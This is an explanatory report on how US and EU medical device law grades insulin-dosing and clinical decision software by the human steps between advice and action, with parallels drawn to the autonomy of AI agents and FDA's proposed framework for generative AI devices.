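# Grading AI agent autonomy by whether a human stands between advice and action

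## The human step between a recommendation and its effect

Medical device regulators distinguish software that recommends a treatment from software that delivers it. The clearest case is insulin for diabetes. Some programs calculate a dose and show it to a person, who decides whether to inject it, while others command a pump to deliver the dose directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate classification for each. *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers advisory software, whose recommendations a person must carry out, and bars makers from intending it for automated dosing. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers closed-loop controllers, which read a sensor, compute a dose and command its delivery.

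The same distinction applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor. An agent can draft a payment for its user to send, or send the payment itself.

A human step is anything a person must do before the software's output takes effect. Applied to agents, the grading rule for insulin would set stricter requirements on a system the more human steps its developer removes between the system's output and its effect. The rule leaves out how capable the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving out capability has some basis in how researchers define autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and shows that a developer can vary it without changing the model or its tools. *Defining AI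 Agents* (2026) cites a similar definition from the OECD, but adds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Leaving out harm is harder to defend, as the insulin case shows.

### What insulin does, and how a dose goes wrong

Insulin lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin. In type 2 diabetes, the pancreas makes too little or the body has become resistant to it, as FDA's *What is the pancreas?* explains. People with type 1 diabetes, and some with type 2, therefore take insulin. Basal insulin is the steady background supply the body needs day and night. A bolus is a single larger dose taken to cover the carbohydrates in a meal or to correct a high glucose reading.

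Too little insulin does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, although a complete lack of it is an emergency much sooner. Too much can do harm within hours. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sorts low blood glucose, or hypoglycemia, into three levels. Level 1 is below 70 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) but no lower than 54. Level 2 is below 54, where the brain begins to run short of fuel, and calls for immediate action. Level 3 is any episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, and it can progress to seizure, coma or death.

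Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, estimate that 20–40% of people with type 1 diabetes do not feel low blood sugar coming on. For them, confusion may be the first sign. This matters for any scheme that relies on a human check, because an insulin overdose can impair the person who is supposed to notice it.

Doctors judge diabetes treatment by two main measures, HbA1c and time in range. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly two to three months, and the usual goal for adults is below 7%. The American Diabetes Association reports that in a large trial in type 1 diabetes, lowering HbA1c to about 7% rather than 9% cut the development and progression of eye, nerve and kidney complications by 50–76%. Because HbA1c reflects an average, it doesn't show periods of low glucose. Time in range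 is the share of the day that a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, measured by a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn under the skin. Most adults aim for more than 70% of the day in range, with less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

### Judging a dose and carrying it out

A person may take two steps before a calculated dose takes effect. In the review step, they judge whether the dose is right. In the execution step, they deliver it by injecting it or pressing a button. The steps are easy to confuse because one person often does both within a few seconds, but a designer can remove either one.

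Omnipod 5, an insulin pump system made by Insulet, automates most of the execution but leaves the review to the user. Its SmartBolus Calculator suggests a bolus, which the user can deliver, change or cancel, according to the summary attached to the clearance letter from FDA (2023). Because the pump does the injecting, the user only has to press to deliver the dose, and this step mainly gives them a chance to check it first.

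*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a randomized trial of a voice-based AI application that managed basal insulin autonomously for adults with type 2 diabetes. If such a program sets the dose and the patient injects it, a human still carries out the final step, but no clinician has judged the dose. The same is true of an ordinary dose calculator when its user injects whatever dose it displays. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it automation bias.

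Counting only physical acts would therefore be misleading, because it would rate a patient who injects on instruction as better protected than an Omnipod user who reads the suggested dose, lowers it and presses a button. The physical act still has some value because it is slow, happens one dose at a time and gives the patient a moment to reconsider. But a patient can inject without judging whether the dose is right, and catching a wrong dose requires that judgment.

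Researchers who study automation also separate deciding from acting. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues with four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. On its ten-point scale for the last two stages, the robot proposes and the human chooses at level 4, while at level 6 the robot gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. If the human doesn't respond, the robot therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 4.

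### The loop of sensor, algorithm and actuator

A closed-loop insulin controller has three working parts. A continuous glucose monitor's sensor measures glucose in the fluid around the cells and transmits the readings. An algorithm, running on the pump, a phone or another computer, turns the readings into dosing instructions. The actuator, the part that carries out the instructions, is a pump that infuses insulin under the skin. Then the cycle repeats. The MiniMed 670G, the first automated insulin delivery system to receive regulatory approval, adjusted basal insulin every five minutes, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. FDA counts the patient as a fourth part, since meals, exercise and metabolism keep changing the glucose level that the other three parts are meant to steady.

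*Artificial Pancreas*, from NIDDK, the US government's diabetes research institute, explains that most such systems are "hybrid" because the user must count and enter carbohydrates at mealtimes. A hybrid closed loop adjusts some insulin by itself but still needs the user to announce meals or confirm some doses. Insulin infused under the skin works more slowly than a meal raises glucose, so the software does better if it knows about the meal in advance. Systems that go further are sometimes called "fully closed-loop", a term that *Fully closed-loop systems* describes as contested.

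An AI agent runs a similar cycle, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. The agent's sensor is whatever it can read, such as files, web pages and the results of its last command. The dosing algorithm is replaced by a language model inside a harness, the software that runs the cycle and passes the model's instructions to the tools, which are the actuator. The example agent in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* can navigate a user interface, browse the web, execute code and write documents on a computer it shares with its user. The computer corresponds roughly to the patient's body, and the user keeps changing it while the agent works, as a patient does by eating or going for a run.

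The parts of an insulin controller correspond fairly well to those of an AI agent, but their action spaces, the sets of all actions they can take, differ. The controller can give more of one drug, less of it, or none, whereas an agent that can execute code has a much longer list of possible actions.

### Device classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes (the European Union uses four: I, IIa, IIb and III). Class I is for devices where general controls, the rules that apply to all devices, are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These rules include registration, good manufacturing practice and truthful labeling. Class II is for devices where general controls fall short but FDA knows enough to write special controls, which are extra requirements for that one type of device. Class III is for devices where, according to FDA guidance,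 even general and special controls cannot provide that assurance. The class depends on the intended use, meaning what the maker says the device is for.

A device's class largely determines its route to market. A class III device needs premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most class II devices go through a lighter process, named after section 510(k) of the statute. The maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. *Premarket Notification 510(k) and De Novo Requests* (2022), a set of training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute, explains that this process results in "clearance", not "approval".

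The law automatically puts any new type of device, meaning one with no predicate, in class III until FDA acts, whatever its risk. To change that, the maker can file a De Novo request arguing that general controls, or general and special controls together, would be enough. If FDA agrees, it writes a new classification, and later devices of the same type can use the first one as their predicate. If FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*.

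Both kinds of insulin software went through De Novo classification. DreaMed Diabetes requested it for Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin adjustments, in August 2017 and received it in June 2018. Tandem Diabetes Care requested it for Control-IQ, which commands the pump, in July 2019 and received it that December. Each type began in class III because it was new, regardless of its autonomy, and ended in class II. Once a predicate exists, FDA can clear changes on fairly light evidence. For example, FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 controller with a lower glucose target, 100 mg/dL instead of 110, and the clinical support was a computer simulation compared with real-world results at the older setting.

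### One dose, four arrangements

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. She needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, and one more for every 50 mg/dL by which her glucose exceeds her target of 120. Her monitor shows 220, and no earlier dose is still working. In simplified form:

dose = 60/10 + (220 − 120)/50 = 6 + 2 = 8 units

Now suppose the sensor is wrong and her glucose is really 150 mg/dL. The right dose is 6.6 units, so 8 units is 1.4 too many. Each extra unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the excess takes her about 70 mg/dL below her target, to 50 mg/dL, which is level 2 hypoglycemia. What could stop a sensor error like this, or a software error, depends on how the dose reaches her.

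| Arrangement | What she gets | Human steps left | FDA category | Who can stop the error before the insulin goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | A reading of 220 | Work out the dose, judge it, deliver it | Class II glucose monitor | She can, at every step |
| Recommended | "8 units" | Judge the dose, inject it | Class II insulin therapy adjustment device | She can, before injecting |
| Held for confirmation | "8 units" and a button | Judge the dose, press | Class II insulin therapy adjustment device | She can, before pressing |
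| Delivered automatically | Insulin, in small amounts | None for each dose | Class II automated glycemic controller | Nobody at that moment; only limits set beforehand |

With the reading alone, she has to use the suspicious number herself. If it does not fit how she feels or what she last ate, she can prick her finger and check. She can also make mistakes that no sensor would, such as forgetting her ratio or dividing wrong. Removing a human step therefore removes a source of errors as well as a check on them. Regulators already treat monitors that give live readings more strictly than software that only organizes past readings and recommends nothing. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) puts the monitors in class II, while eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system* (2019) puts the software in class I and exempts it from 510(k)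 notification.

With a recommendation, she doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but the sensor error is harder to notice because 8 units looks about as reasonable as 6.6. To catch the error, she has to go back and check the reading. The FDA requires makers of such software to show that users can understand and interpret its recommendations. This helps prevent users from misreading the screen, but does little to help them notice a wrong recommendation that looks reasonable.

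When a pump holds an insulin dose until the user confirms it, she no longer injects by hand, and confirmation is her one chance to intervene. If she does nothing, the pump gives no bolus, which protects her from a mistaken dose but leaves her glucose high after dinner. Somewhat surprisingly, FDA classifies a calculator connected to a pump under the same regulation as one whose user injects by hand. The confirmation button, however, is part of the calculator's user interface, which counts as part of the pump for regulatory purposes.

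In automatic delivery, the controller would not give 8 units at once. The Omnipod 5 algorithm delivers very small boluses and can increase, decrease or pause them as readings come in. This limits the effect of any one wrong reading, but if the sensor stays wrong, the next calculation will be wrong too. The woman can respond to an alert, eat something or switch to manual mode, but she cannot take back insulin already under her skin. Anything that stops the error earlier has to come from people who worked on the system beforehand, which is why FDA restricts these controllers to sensors and pumps that have met standards of their own. Omnipod 5 combines two of the arrangements. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* confirms that the bolus calculator also works in automated mode, so at dinner she would confirm the meal dose while the controller went on adjusting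 her background insulin.

The device class is II in all four rows, but the list of special controls grows from three headings for the software that recommends to eight for the software that commands the pump. If medical regulation supports the grading rule, it does so through those lists.

Developers of AI agents have begun to write similar scales. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels at which an agent may only observe, may analyze and recommend, may act after human approval, or may act alone within fixed bounds. These levels closely match the four insulin arrangements, except that the lowest excludes even analysis. The scheme also has a higher level, at which an agent acts alone and hands part of its authority to other agents, which no insulin pump does.

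## How United States rules separate advice from action

The device classes apply only to products that are legally medical devices, and some advisory software is not. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed certain decision support software from the definition of a device. A developer whose program qualifies for this exclusion can sell it without FDA's permission and without meeting special controls. A program qualifies only if a health care professional can examine the reasons for its advice, even when a person carries out that advice.

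### Four criteria for leaving device law

Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In simplified form, following FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as heart-monitoring leads.
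2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

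The first two criteria limit the data the software may use. FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but counts a continuous glucose monitor's readings as a pattern because they are repeated measurements over time. It acknowledges a continuum between the two. Similarly, software may work from a radiologist's written findings but not from the scan itself. In effect, a person or a regulated device has to interpret the raw signal before unregulated software can use it.

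Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that offers a clinician a list of options, ranked or unranked. It does not accept software that replaces or directs the clinician's judgment, and giving a single specific diagnosis or treatment instruction normally counts as directing it.

Congress also made device status depend on potential harm. Software that meets the statutory test for class III remains a device even if it passes all four criteria. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring other software back under device law after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

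### Why a human act is not enough

Two of FDA's examples differ mainly in what the clinician can see. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and gives a clinician a ranked list of treatments, for cancer in one case and depression in the other. The clinician has enough time and training to assess the studies, and makes the final choice. The cancer software is outside device law because it identifies the studies behind the list, summarizes how strong each one is and points out which ones best match the patient. The depression software is a device because its developer does not supply the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. The human steps are the same in both cases, so counting them would not distinguish the two.

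Evidence of accuracy does not make up for a missing explanation either. In another example, a developer trains software on 100,000 mammography cases from ten clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. FDA still counts the software as a device, because the clinician cannot tell which information it used, whether the developer validated it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

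FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. Such a warning might have helped the woman in the insulin example notice the sensor error.

These rules give the clinician a chance to review the advice but don't ensure that they will. FDA suggests that some developers test whether users can follow the explanation, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. A doctor could accept the top suggestion every time without changing the software's legal status.

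FDA accounts for automation bias when time is short. It reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision cannot adequately consider other information, so it does not accept that software for urgent tasks allows independent review. The only source it cites on this point is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

A calculator that suggests mealtime insulin doses to a patient fails because the patient is not a health care professional and the decision is time-critical. Neither reason depends on who delivers the insulin.

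### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a new version on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction to it on January 29. The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, so it remains a device in law. But under a policy called enforcement discretion, FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* describes the new position as more permissive than the old one.

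Under this policy, a program can recommend one specific antibiotic to a doctor after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The developer has no reason to add worse options just to satisfy the law. But the policy also relaxes the rules where review can most easily become a formality, because a doctor who sees one answer can agree without comparing options, as a doctor choosing from a list must.

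FDA also moved time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device under either version, but the new version ties that status more clearly to the lack of time for review. The change also limits the policy on single recommendations, which covers only software that passes the fourth criterion. The policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. FDA draws a similar distinction between software that recommends care for chronic low back pain and software that recommends care for acute pain after an injury.

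The revision did not extend the exclusion to software that advises patients or caregivers. Such software is still a device, however well it explains its recommendations, although FDA chooses not to regulate some lower-risk software under other policies.

Commentators disagree about how much this matters. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the changes as incremental. *Clinical decision support* (2026), a DocNotes blog post, describes a meaningful expansion of what sophisticated software can do without FDA oversight, and warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, by the insurer Medmarc, reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended the revision by arguing that the agency had to adapt to the times. It adds that stakeholders had given the 2022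 version poor reviews.

The four criteria have not changed, but the policy on single recommendations frees more software from active regulation. The worry about explanations is harder to answer, because FDA does not review excluded software before clinicians start using it. In practice, the developer decides whether its own explanation is good enough.

### A diagnosis that no clinician reviews

IDx-DR is software that takes over the review step but leaves treatment to people. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. It makes this decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result, according to the *AI White Paper* (2025) from AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association. FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018 through the De Novo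 process and placed it in class II. It could not qualify for the decision support exclusion because it analyzes a medical image and gives a specific diagnostic result.

The remaining human steps protect patients from false positives but not from missed disease. If IDx-DR reports disease in a healthy eye, a specialist examines the patient before any treatment and can correct the error. If it misses disease, the patient goes home without a specialist's exam or treatment, and the damage may progress for a year before anyone looks at the eye again.

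### FDA's proposed chart for generative AI

The decision support exclusion either applies to a product or does not. FDA has since raised the idea of a graded scheme for devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce open-ended output such as text, in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

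FDA's chart has two axes. One is the activity the software performs, and the other is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The activity axis has four levels, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Level of activity | Example | Who can stop an error before it takes effect |
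|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event | The reader, who decides what to do about it, if anything |
| Action-directing information | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | The reader, who can follow it or not |
| Action under clinician supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders while a clinician oversees it | The supervising clinician |
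| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own | Nobody at that moment |

The second axis accounts for risk, which the grading rule for insulin leaves out. That rule would always set stricter requirements for software that prescribes on its own than for software that only advises, but FDA's chart allows exceptions. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting thrombolysis, or clot-dissolving treatment, in a stroke patient, even if clinicians supervise both to a similar degree. The risk of giving advice varies just as widely. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consulting firm for makers of medical software, reports that FDA places advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the chart. FDA places advice on whether to go to the emergency department with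 chest pain, or on how to adjust basal insulin, high on the chart.

Autonomy still matters because more autonomous software gets less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to harm the patient. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose a program writes a wrong prescription for 1 patient in 100. If a supervising clinician stops nine out of ten of these errors, 1 patient in 1,000 gets the wrong drug. If the clinician approves everything, 1 patient in 100 still gets the wrong drug, even though the program is officially supervised.

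The order of the levels therefore assumes that supervision works. FDA seems aware of this. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency notes that some uses may call for testing the human and the AI together rather than the AI alone. Such a test could show how many errors the supervisor actually stops.

FDA lists assigning a diagnosis as one example of action. IDx-DR is not a generative AI device, but by this logic it would count as acting on its own, even though it provides no treatment. The insulin pump that holds a dose for confirmation is harder to classify because the patient supervises it, while the chart's third level refers to a health care professional.

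### When information becomes an instruction

The boundary between the first two levels is gradual. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on an action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". FDA adds that a line such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an action-directing output less directive.

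Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to raise their basal insulin by four units, then adds a disclaimer suggesting they check with someone first. The patient can still change the dose that evening without speaking to anyone, whereas a pump's confirmation button requires a person to approve the change.

Chatbots are also harder to classify because they may begin with general information and become more directive as the user supplies details. FDA is therefore considering assessing software over realistic conversations rather than one answer at a time. A developer could not settle the product's level just by labeling it educational.

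FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than the same software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. It raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA links this concern to the independent-review criterion for decision support software, although the two do not match exactly.

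Sometimes even a professional cannot judge an output. A measurement may not direct any action, but its user often has no independent way to verify it. For this reason, FDA is considering placing measurement and laboratory test functions higher on the axis of consequences. The wrong glucose reading in the insulin example was such a measurement.

When software advises people on whether to seek care, FDA counts both too little caution and too much as errors. Sending too few people to the emergency department delays needed treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and may teach users to ignore the advice.

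### What FDA asks about agents

FDA discusses AI agents separately in the paper but does not propose separate rules for them. Some health care uses of agents, such as care coordination and clinical documentation, may fall outside device law. Hall Render explains that new questions arise when an agent does meet the definition of a device, for example because it controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. FDA asks how autonomy, the use of outside tools, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard an agent must meet, and whether fewer opportunities for human review call for additional oversight.

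The tests that FDA is considering may offer part of an answer. Its general plan for generative AI resembles how doctors qualify. Developers would first run benchmark tests of knowledge and safe behavior, then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical use. They could do this through shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working clinic but its output does not affect anyone's care. For agents, Innolitics lists additional tests of whether the system plans within safe limits, recognizes when a tool has failed, and stops for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. That checkpoint would keep a person involved where a mistake is hardest to undo, without requiring approval for every step.

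FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Clinicians might review samples of real outputs, and developers might repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though FDA recognizes that it would have to evaluate those systems too. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers, strongly favors this trade, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no study before launch could predict. Lenz is more doubtful, because FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them. Reviewing a sample of last month's prescriptions can mainly protect later patients, whereas a clinician who checks a prescription beforehand can protect the patient about to receive it.

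### Reactions to the proposal

The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. About two weeks after the October 19 deadline, Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device makers.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them, since FDA does not make clear where information becomes action-directing. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between levels would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. A developer might add an approval button for a clinician to move a product from autonomous to supervised, even if the clinician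 had no time to check anything.

The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It wants FDA to trace the path from an output to a clinical action, including whether anyone reviews the output and how qualified that person is. This approach would bring the chart closer to a count of meaningful human steps, but it would not necessarily favor patient-facing software, because the path from a suggested insulin dose to an injection is short and often includes no professional.

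Provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). Providers have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but if they are right that the makers can best evaluate the devices, a clinician's review offers less protection than is assumed in the fourth criterion and the chart's supervised level.

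Binding rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. FDA has not yet explained how much evidence each part of the chart would require, or how the chart relates to classes I, II and III. Until it does, its policy will probably develop through decisions on individual products, such as its December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a language-model product that works under clinician supervision.

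## How European rules grade advice and automatic treatment

The European Union already grades medical software in binding law. Its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), uses 22 rules to sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 covers software that gives people information for medical decisions. Rule 22 covers devices that assess a patient and adjust the treatment themselves.

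A device's class determines who checks it before sale. Makers of most class I devices check their own products. From class IIa upward, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess devices. In classes IIa and IIb, the notified body usually examines the technical files of a representative sample of the maker's devices. In class III, it examines the file of every device, and the maker normally also has to run a clinical investigation.

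### Advice graded by the harm it could do

Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the resulting decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

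Software that only gives advice can therefore be in the highest class, class III, even when a human still decides and carries out the treatment. The main guidance on these rules, MDCG 2019-11, comes from a group of national regulators chaired by the European Commission. One of its class III examples is software that analyzes images to guide treatment decisions in acute stroke, where a doctor reads the result, chooses the treatment and gives it.

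Rule 11 does not take the quality of human review into account. It assumes that somebody will make the decision, and does not distinguish a doctor who can examine the reasons for a recommendation from a patient who cannot. American law makes that distinction, so FDA's example of software that ranks cancer treatments and explains the evidence falls outside device law. The European guidance places software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor in class IIa, so a notified body has to certify its maker.

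The rule also sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be. In the insulin example, the woman could probably correct the effect of the wrong dose with sugar, but a larger error while she slept could kill her. The maker of a dose calculator might cite the first scenario to argue for class IIb, and a notified body might cite the second to insist on class III. Read literally, "may cause" death would put much treatment advice in class III. The guidance puts less there than a literal reading would, so in practice regulators must be judging which harms are plausible enough to count.

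### Closed loops and defibrillators in class III

Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". The MDR gives two examples, closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. The defibrillators analyze a heart rhythm to determine whether it needs a shock. A classification chart from BSI, a British standards and certification organization, marks Rule 22 as new in the MDR.

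This rule raises an insulin pump's class by one step. Rule 12 places devices that administer medicines in class IIa, or in IIb if they do so in a potentially hazardous way, as an insulin pump can. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device. Where several rules apply, the strictest applies. A pump that would otherwise be in class IIb therefore moves to class III once a controller uses sensor readings to set the dose, even though the drug and the pump are unchanged. A hybrid closed loop is probably in class III too, because its controller still adjusts background insulin by itself.

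This is the closest either legal system comes to the grading rule for insulin, because the class rises when the developer removes a human step. But Rule 22 has only one step and ignores how much harm the device could do. A closed-loop device whose worst error was mild discomfort would also be in class III if its diagnostic function significantly determined the treatment.

Applied to the four ways of delivering the woman's dinner dose, the European rules give roughly these results:

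| Arrangement | Class in the United States | Likely class in the European Union | Main reason for the European class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | II | IIa or IIb | Monitoring, with IIb for immediate danger |
| Recommended | II | IIb or III | Rule 11, depending on the harm a wrong dose may cause |
| Held for confirmation | II | IIb or III | The pump's class, or Rule 11 if that is stricter |
| Delivered automatically | II | III | Rule 22 |

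If a notified body already places the dose calculator in class III, automating the delivery does not change its class at all.

### Whether a closed loop belongs in class II or class III

A European maker has no equivalent of the De Novo request, which Tandem used to get its insulin controller into class II. The Commission can reclassify a group of devices on public health grounds if new evidence supports it, but otherwise the legislature has to change the rules.

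The strongest reason for a fixed class III is that nobody checks the device's calculation before it affects the patient, so testing before sale has to find errors that a user might otherwise have caught. Class III devices are normally expected to undergo a clinical investigation, whereas FDA accepted a computer simulation for Omnipod 5's lower glucose target. A fixed rule also suits Europe's decentralized system, in which notified bodies compete for makers' business. If each body could decide which closed loops were safe enough for class IIb, a maker could look for a lenient one.

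The American approach has the advantage of being specific. For example, special controls can require a maker to test the sensor connection or show what happens when communication fails, while a higher class mainly brings more scrutiny of whatever evidence the maker presents. The FDA can also relax the requirements for marketing a type of device as it learns how that type fails. If a closed loop controls glucose more safely than its user would by hand, a costly route to market may leave some patients relying on the more dangerous manual method for longer.

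New types of device also start in class III in the United States, so the two systems differ mainly in what happens once regulators understand a device. The American approach seems better for insulin, where the controller handles one drug and doctors can measure the result. But it depends on the regulator knowing which controls to write, and a regulator would have good reason to keep an unfamiliar closed loop in class III until it knew.

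### The revised guidance and the proposed reform

The European Commission published a revised version of MDCG 2019-11 on June 17, 2025 (*Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, and the revision left the grading largely as it was. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications, including a scope that now refers to AI, but no substantive changes. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) highlights new advice on applying Rule 11 to software for preventing disease and more emphasis on stating the intended purpose precisely.

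A larger change may come from the Commission's proposal of December 16, 2025 to amend the device rules. RAPS reported that, according to a Commission official, the aim for software was to match its class more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying it too high. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would rewrite Rule 11 and leave Rule 22 unchanged.

The new Rule 11 would start from class I instead of IIa. It would then consider how serious the patient's situation is and whether the output is meant to "drive" or merely "inform" clinical management. These terms come from a framework by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from several countries. In that framework, information drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, and informs care if it will not trigger action soon. A third level, above both, covers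 output that someone will use immediately to treat or diagnose. Read alongside the framework, the proposal would work like this:

| Patient's situation | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output that drives care | Output that informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

This resembles the two-axis chart that the FDA proposed for generative AI eight months later. The current Rule 11 has no separate criterion for the role of the output.

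The draft wording, however, does not name the level for treating or diagnosing. It puts output for a critical situation in class III and output that drives care in a critical situation in class IIb. Software that drives care in a critical situation fits both descriptions, and the MDR's existing instruction to apply the strictest rule would put it in class III. The draft also puts output for a non-serious situation in class IIa without limiting this to treatment or diagnosis, which leaves almost nothing in class I. Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, welcomes the aim of placing more software in class I but argues that the draft fails to achieve it.

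The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, reports that national governments broadly support the proposal but want further work, and that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Parliament's public health committee voted on December 3, 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

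On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. These companies earn money from such checks, but the proposal would indeed reduce them. For example, notified bodies could audit a maker every 24 months instead of every 12 if its record gave no cause for concern.

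### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies alongside the device rules. Its main safety requirements cover "high-risk" systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

The first way an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. AI software in class IIa or above therefore generally counts as high-risk, while most class I software does not. If the new Rule 11 did move some software down to class I, that software would also stop being high-risk by this route.

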